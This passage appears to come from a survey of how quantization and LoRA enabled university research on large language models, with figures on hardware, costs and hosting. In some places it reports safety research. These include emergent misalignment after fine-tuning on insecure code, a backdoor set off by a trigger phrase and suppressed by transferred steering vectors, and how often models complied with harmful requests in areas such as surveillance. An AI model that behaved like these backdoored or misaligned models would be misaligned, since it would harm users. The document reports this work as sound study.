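Tan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Alpaca data with 5% harmful examples, which raised its harmfulness score to 40.4%. Q-realign lowered the score to 7.9% and reduced accuracy on MMLU by less than a point. Repairing a 7B model took about 40 minutes on one RTX 4090, a desktop graphics card with 24 GB of memory. These results are for 8-bit weights and activations, so they don't show that the method works as well at 4 bits.

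#### A repaired copy is not the original

The repairs are useful to someone who wants a safe model, but a researcher studying the original needs a copy that behaves the same way. Al Hakim and colleagues protected the weights most important for safety and fairness by keeping 60% of all weights at 16 bits and rounding the rest with AWQ. This averages about 11 bits per weight, which gives up much of the memory saving. It also raised the share of Llama-3.1-8B's Korean answers that were safe from 15.2% in the original to 66.1%. A group that used this copy to study how Llama handles Korean would reach the wrong conclusion.

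### What to report

Kadadekar's whole project took about 150 GPU-hours, and a laptop with a 12 GB GPU ran the models below 7B. Comparing one copy with its original is much cheaper, so a study that draws safety conclusions from a quantized model should normally include that comparison. It should report:

- **The exact copy.** This means the file or the settings that produced it, including the method, the number of bits, the block size, the software version and any sample data. If the procedure trained the model, a 16-bit model trained on the same data is the right control.
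- **Both refusal rates.** The original and the copy should answer the same prompts in the same software with the same chat template. Harmless requests belong in the test too, because a copy that refuses everything would otherwise look safe.
- **Changes in both directions.** Individual answers are unstable. In Kaya's tests, 8-bit rounding changed the label of 3% to 10% of the answers without significantly changing the overall rate. An 8-bit copy therefore shows how much variation to expect when little has changed.
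- **The uncertainty.** If a share c of n prompts changes label, the 95% margin of error for the difference in rates is roughly 1.96 × √(c/n). For 18% of labels, as in two of Kaya's 4-bit models, 100 prompts give a margin of about 8 points and 562 prompts about 3.5.
- **How the answers were judged.** A person should check a sample, especially the answers whose label changed. Gibberish and answers cut off by a length limit need their own categories. For Qwen2.5-3B, Kaya's automatic judge found an increase of 6.2 points in harmful replies, while human labels gave 19.4.

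Some groups can't run the original model. For them, an 8-bit copy is the best available substitute in the comparison, because Kaya found no significant change in refusals at 8 bits. However, Chen and colleagues' results with AWQ are a reason not to treat the copy as identical to the original.

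## How much these methods explain, and what one GPU still cannot reach

University research on large models grew quickly after 2022, but memory-saving methods were only one of several things that changed. Hao and colleagues found that papers on foundation models, a category that includes large language models, rose from 2.1% of accepted papers at eight conferences in 2022 to 34.6% in 2024. About three quarters of the papers they examined had a senior author at an academic institution. Most projects still used one to eight GPUs, so access to more GPUs can't explain the growth. Some of the growth may only be a change in vocabulary, because the team identified papers by keywords in their titles and abstracts.

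### Open weights, software and better GPUs

Open weights are the most basic cause, because quantization and LoRA need an existing model to work on. Open weights would have led to a lot of research without either method. A 7B model takes 14 GB at 16 bits, so anyone with a 24 GB desktop card could run one uncompressed. Of the papers that Hao and colleagues classified, 48.7% dealt with running finished models, 36.1% with training them further and 13.3% with pretraining, which means training a model from scratch. Much of the work on finished models probably needed neither method, and some of it used closed models through paid services.

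Common software made the methods easy to use. Hugging Face Transformers supports bitsandbytes, so loading a model in 8 or 4 bits takes one extra setting. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* shows that adding LoRA takes two extra commands in PEFT, Hugging Face's library for parameter-efficient fine-tuning. A student could therefore try either method in an afternoon without understanding how it works.

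The best adoption figures cover everyone who downloads models from Hugging Face, not just universities. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) examined the 200 most downloaded models in each week from June 2020 to August 2025. Together, these 2,875 models account for about half of all downloads.

| | Up to 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
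| Share of downloads: quantized models | 0.0% | 1.1% | 3.8% | 12.2% |
| Share of downloads: models made with parameter-efficient fine-tuning | 0.7% | 6.1% | 6.5% | 8.8% |
| Average size of a downloaded model | 215M | 827M | 1.76B | 20.8B |

These shares are a rough guide to research use. Only about a fifth of the 2025 downloads were for models that generate text, and many hobbyists use LoRA to teach image generators a new style. But bitsandbytes quantizes a model while loading it, so the download counts as an ordinary 16-bit model. The figures also exclude adapters that researchers train and never upload. The median downloaded model had only 406 million parameters in 2025, far too few to need either method.

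*The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging* (2026) reports that Hugging Face also hosted hundreds of thousands of shared adapters. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had the most, but only 958 of its adapters passed the study's checks on licence, file format and type.

GPUs also improved. Chen and colleagues calculated the peak speed of the largest set-up that each language-processing paper reported. The median rose from 91 trillion operations per second in 2020 to 1,248 trillion in 2025, and the share of papers using only one or two GPUs fell from 49.5% to 35.9%. Papers with industry authors reported more powerful hardware, so university hardware probably improved less.

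GPU memory also grew. The V100, the most common GPU in the early years, had 16 or 32 GB, and the A100 that overtook it has 40 or 80 GB. With two 80 GB A100s, a group could study the activations of a 70B model without quantizing it.

Hosted services came too late to explain much of the growth up to 2024. NDIF began that year, and most university services came later. Government grants mattered earlier. Hao and colleagues found that 85.5% of the papers that named a type of funder had government funding, although few papers named one. National computing centres mainly helped universities that were already strong in research. According to Allen and Taufer, about 71% of the centres' users from 2014 to 2023 were researchers at R1 universities, the most research-intensive ones in the US, and they used roughly three quarters of the computing time.

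### What needed the methods and what they made cheaper

Quantization and LoRA probably explain only a small part of the growth in the number of papers. They had a larger effect on which experiments a small group could run, as the table shows for a group with one 48 GB card. The figures for fine-tuning without these methods are based on 12 bytes per parameter and exclude activations.

| Experiment | Memory without the methods | Memory with them | What one 48 GB card needs |
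| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Running a 7B model | 14 GB | 3.5 GB at 4 bits | Neither method |
| Running a 70B model | 140 GB | 35 GB at 4 bits | Quantization |
| Fine-tuning a 7B model | 84 GB | About 15 GB with LoRA | LoRA |
| Fine-tuning a 33B model | 396 GB | About 24 GB with QLoRA | Both |
| Fine-tuning a 65B model | 780 GB | About 45 GB with QLoRA | Both |

Quantization mattered most to university groups with one or a few smaller GPUs. For a group with eight 80 GB GPUs, it was mostly a way to save money, since such a group could already run a 70B model at 16 bits, fully fine-tune a 33B model, or train a 16-bit LoRA adapter for a 70B model. LoRA expanded what even these well-equipped groups could do, because a 70B model is too large to fully fine-tune on eight such GPUs.

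### Why access was not enough

Many researchers who study the internal workings of models did not move to more capable models once they could run them, which suggests that memory was not the main obstacle. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, who built NDIF, started with the 411 works cited in a 2024 review of this field. They removed surveys, tutorials and other works without experiments, works published before 2019, and papers that studied only closed models, custom models or designs other than the transformer, the standard design for language models.

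For each of the 184 remaining papers, the team identified the largest model studied and looked up its MMLU score. Some older models had no published score, so the team estimated one from models of similar size. In 60.6% of the papers published since February 2023, the largest model scored below 40% on a test where random guessing scores 25%. In 2019 and 2020, the median newly released open model was 2.7 times as large as the median model studied. In 2024, it was 10.3 times as large.

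Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues suggest that engineering was part of the problem, because researchers who use a very large model have to split it among several GPUs and make their own code work with the divided and perhaps quantized weights. That is a good explanation for the lack of work on models above 70B, but a weaker one for the 60.6%. The 13B LLaMA model scored 46.9% on MMLU in the QLoRA experiments and takes only 13 GB at 8 bits, so a group with one 24 GB card could have studied a model above the threshold without splitting it.

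The threshold makes the result look worse because it groups papers on the original 7B LLaMA, which scored 35.1%, with papers on much older and smaller models as research on weak models. Publication delays matter too, since many papers from early 2023 describe experiments that began before LLaMA existed. The list also comes from a single review, which may favour well-known lines of work that began on small models.

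Some researchers also had good reasons to choose a small model. Tracing how a model produces an answer, component by component, takes much more work when the model has more layers. Using the same model as earlier papers makes the results easier to compare. The survey recorded which models researchers used but not why, so it can't show whether they chose small models for these reasons or because they lacked hardware or engineering help.

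*Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024), a Georgetown survey of AI researchers in the US, received 533 full or partial responses. About two thirds of those who finished the survey worked in academia. For their most significant recent project, 90% rated specialised knowledge or skills as very or extremely important, compared with 52% for large amounts of computing power. If their budget doubled, 52% would first hire people and about a fifth would first buy computing power.

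Lack of computing power had led 76% of respondents to revise a project at least sometimes, though 43% said they had never rejected one for that reason in the previous two years. Those who already used the most computing power were the most worried about having enough in future, especially in academia.

The survey took place in spring and summer 2022, before LLaMA and ChatGPT, so it is weak evidence about people who now want to experiment on a 70B language model. Academic and industry respondents reported similar numbers of GPU-hours for their most demanding project, but an old GPU does much less computation in an hour than a new one.

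Citation data also suggest that researchers can do influential work on modest hardware. Chen and colleagues ranked papers by the computing power of their reported GPUs. In each year from 2020 to 2023, the top fifth of papers accounted for 84% to 90% of the total computing power but only 27% to 32% of citations. After adjusting for year, conference and topic, a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a citation rank 3.5 percentile points higher. These figures cover only published papers, so they leave out projects that researchers abandoned for lack of GPUs.

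Memory-saving methods also do little to close the gap with industry, because companies can use them too. Dettmers and colleagues expected LLM.int8() to be most helpful to researchers with the fewest resources. But they also warned that it might widen the gap by letting organisations with many GPUs serve more models on the same hardware.

### What remains out of reach in late 2026

The largest open-weight models don't fit on a typical university machine, even at low precision. A model with a trillion parameters takes 500 GB at 4 bits per parameter, which requires seven 80 GB GPUs before allowing any memory for the key-value cache. LoRA doesn't reduce the memory needed for these weights. Full fine-tuning would take 12 TB at 12 bytes per parameter, or 150 such GPUs. Offloading the experts to CPU memory allows some LoRA training with fewer GPUs, but it is slow.

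NHR@FAU, the computing centre at the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg in Germany, tried to offer its users Kimi K2.6, a trillion-parameter model, on eight workstation-class GPUs with 96 GB each. The weights left little room for the cache, and one user described interactive sessions stalling in a queue. Another user asked for GLM 5.2, which would have needed 16 H100s at 8 bits.

#### Pretraining, reinforcement learning and closed models

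Pretraining is limited more by computation than by memory. A standard estimate of the number of operations is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from two operations per parameter and token in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. Llama-3-8B trained on about 16 trillion tokens, which gives roughly 7.7 × 10²³ operations. At a good sustained speed of 400 trillion operations per second, one H100 would need about 60 years and eight would need more than seven. LoRA can't replace this stage, because there is no pretrained model to freeze. Training in 4 bits can speed up the arithmetic on the newest GPUs, but nowhere near enough to make such a run practical on one machine.

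LoRA is more useful in reinforcement learning, where it can match full fine-tuning with very few trained parameters, but the model still has to generate all the practice answers. Answering 10,000 problems 32 times each, at an average of 10,000 tokens per answer, requires 3.2 billion tokens, which take about 18 days to generate at 2,000 tokens per second. Large companies repeat this with many more problems, and often with tasks in which the model also has to run programs and wait for the results. Quantization can make generation faster, but it doesn't reduce the number of answers that training needs.

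Neither method gives researchers access to a closed model. Some companies let customers fine-tune their models for a fee, which is how Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code. But customers can test only how the fine-tuned model behaves.

#### The growing gap in computing power

University computing capacity is also growing more slowly than industry's. In *Survey of HPC in US Research Institutions*, Shu, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared the large shared computers of about 50 leading US universities with those of national laboratories and companies. They estimated that capacity grows by about 18% a year at universities, 43% at national laboratories and 78% in industry. At those rates, universities would have 2.3 times their original capacity after five years, and industry would have 18 times.

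The comparison leaves out small clusters and desktop cards, which many academic groups use, so it is a poor guide to the hardware of any single group. Universities also differ a lot. Texas A&M, for example, was investing $45 million in a system with 760 of NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs, the generation that includes the H100.

#### Renting LoRA training

Researchers can now train adapters without owning GPUs. Tinker, a service from Thinking Machines Lab, runs LoRA training on open-weight models that its customers choose. University classes can get $250 in free credits per student, according to the company's announcement of research and teaching grants. This gives students access to models that wouldn't fit on their own machines.

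The service offers LoRA but not full fine-tuning, so researchers can't use it to check whether a result depends on the training method. That is a serious limitation for some safety research, since Drake and Eberstadt found that LoRA and full fine-tuning on the same insecure code led to very different rates of misalignment.

Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Primer* recommends an adapter with at least as many parameters as there are tokens in the training answers. For 10,000 answers of 500 tokens each, that is 5 million parameters. A rank-32 adapter on all layers of a 7B model has about 80 million, so the recommendation is easy to meet in most safety experiments. But the recommendation only covers how well the model learns the training data, not the side effects of training.

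#### University-run services

Some universities run open models for their own researchers. NHR@FAU launched its service in October 2025 without dedicated funding. About half a year later, it had issued more than 200 access keys, and on busy days it processed up to a million requests and read or generated more than two billion tokens. Ten users accounted for far more of this use than the other 95%.

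Demand soon exceeded the hardware's capacity. Some requests took up to 45 minutes, and in June 2026 the centre limited access and removed several of its largest models, including Kimi K2.6. The centre has many more GPUs, but the grants that paid for most of them don't allow it to reserve machines permanently for such a service.

Smaller services can run on a few GPUs. *Towards Democratized Academic LLM Hosting* (Ahmed, Deb and colleagues, 2026) describes a Dutch workshop on the subject. Nebula, at VU Amsterdam, served up to about 35 people at once with two GPUs, and TULIP, at Delft University of Technology, used three. AI agents make demand harder to plan for, because one user's agent can send requests continuously. Blablador, a German research service, had to introduce limits after agents became common.

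These services suit experiments that need only a model's answers. A university can also keep the same version available for a whole project, whereas a company may change or withdraw its model halfway through. Researchers who need activations or gradients still have to use NDIF or their own copy of the model.

### Do results carry over to frontier models?

Experiments on models of 10 to 70 billion parameters are useful in themselves, because people use such models. These experiments are more valuable if they also reveal something about frontier models, the most capable ones available, which are mostly closed.

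The best evidence that findings from open models also hold for closed ones is a behavioural study, *Unpredictable Safety* (Bugaud, 2026). Bugaud sent harmful requests in seven areas to five open models with 12 to 70 billion parameters. Compliance depended strongly on the area. Mistral Nemo 12B, for example, helped with every request for a surveillance design but with only 26.7% of requests related to trafficking. Bugaud then repeated the experiment on five closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic. They complied less often overall, but the pattern across areas was the same, with compliance again highest for surveillance and scientific fraud.

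A group that tested only the open models would therefore have found the right weak spots but overestimated how often the closed models comply. The size of the overestimate is uncertain, because Bugaud reached the closed models through GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant whose own instructions may have affected the answers.

The evidence on internal representations covers much smaller models. In *Position*, Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Martian argue that safety methods developed on small models transfer reliably to frontier models. They cite an experiment on 1.5B and 3B models in which researchers had planted a hidden harmful behaviour that a trigger phrase set off. A steering vector from a 0.5B model, translated by a small trained network, reduced the trigger's success rate from nearly 100% to less than 5%. In another experiment they cite, steering vectors from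 1B and 3B Llama models worked in an 8B Llama model.

Transfer from a 3B model to an 8B model is weak support for a claim about frontier models. The second experiment found that models from 1B to 70B represent individual tokens in similar ways, which makes further transfer more plausible, but it didn't test steering at 70B. Translating a vector also requires access to the larger model's internals, so only the company that owns a closed model could do this with it.

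Size may also matter less than how a developer trains its models. *aiXamine* (2026) reports that safety scores in the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families improved up to about 4 billion parameters and then levelled off. On those measures, a 30B model should be a reasonable guide to a larger one from the same family. But the study also found that safety depended mainly on post-training, the instruction and safety training that follows pretraining, so results from one developer's 30B model may not apply to other developers' models of any size.

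Some findings change with model size. Schreiber and Goldstein saw emergent misalignment from insecure code most reliably in models above 200B parameters, and Marks and Tegmark found a common truth direction for "larger than" and "smaller than" only in their 70B model. Other properties might appear only in models too large for universities to study in detail. A trend across several sizes of one model family is better evidence about larger models than a result at a single size, but applying it to them is still extrapolation.

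Upadhyay and colleagues propose that governments require every company that releases a frontier model to also publish a small version, with 0.5% to 5% as many parameters, trained on the same data with the same objectives. For a trillion-parameter model, the small version would have 5 to 50 billion parameters and fit on one university server. This would remove many of the differences in training that make today's open models an uncertain guide to closed ones.

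The cost is probably much higher than they estimate. They put an 8B version at $92,759, including 5,700 GPU-hours to train it from scratch. At 400 trillion operations per second, those GPU-hours are enough for about 170 billion tokens, roughly 1% of what Llama-3-8B trained on. Training on 16 trillion tokens would take more than 500,000 GPU-hours and cost about $6.5 million at the same hourly price. A large AI company could easily afford that, but a university couldn't do it on the company's behalf because the university has neither the training data nor the original model.
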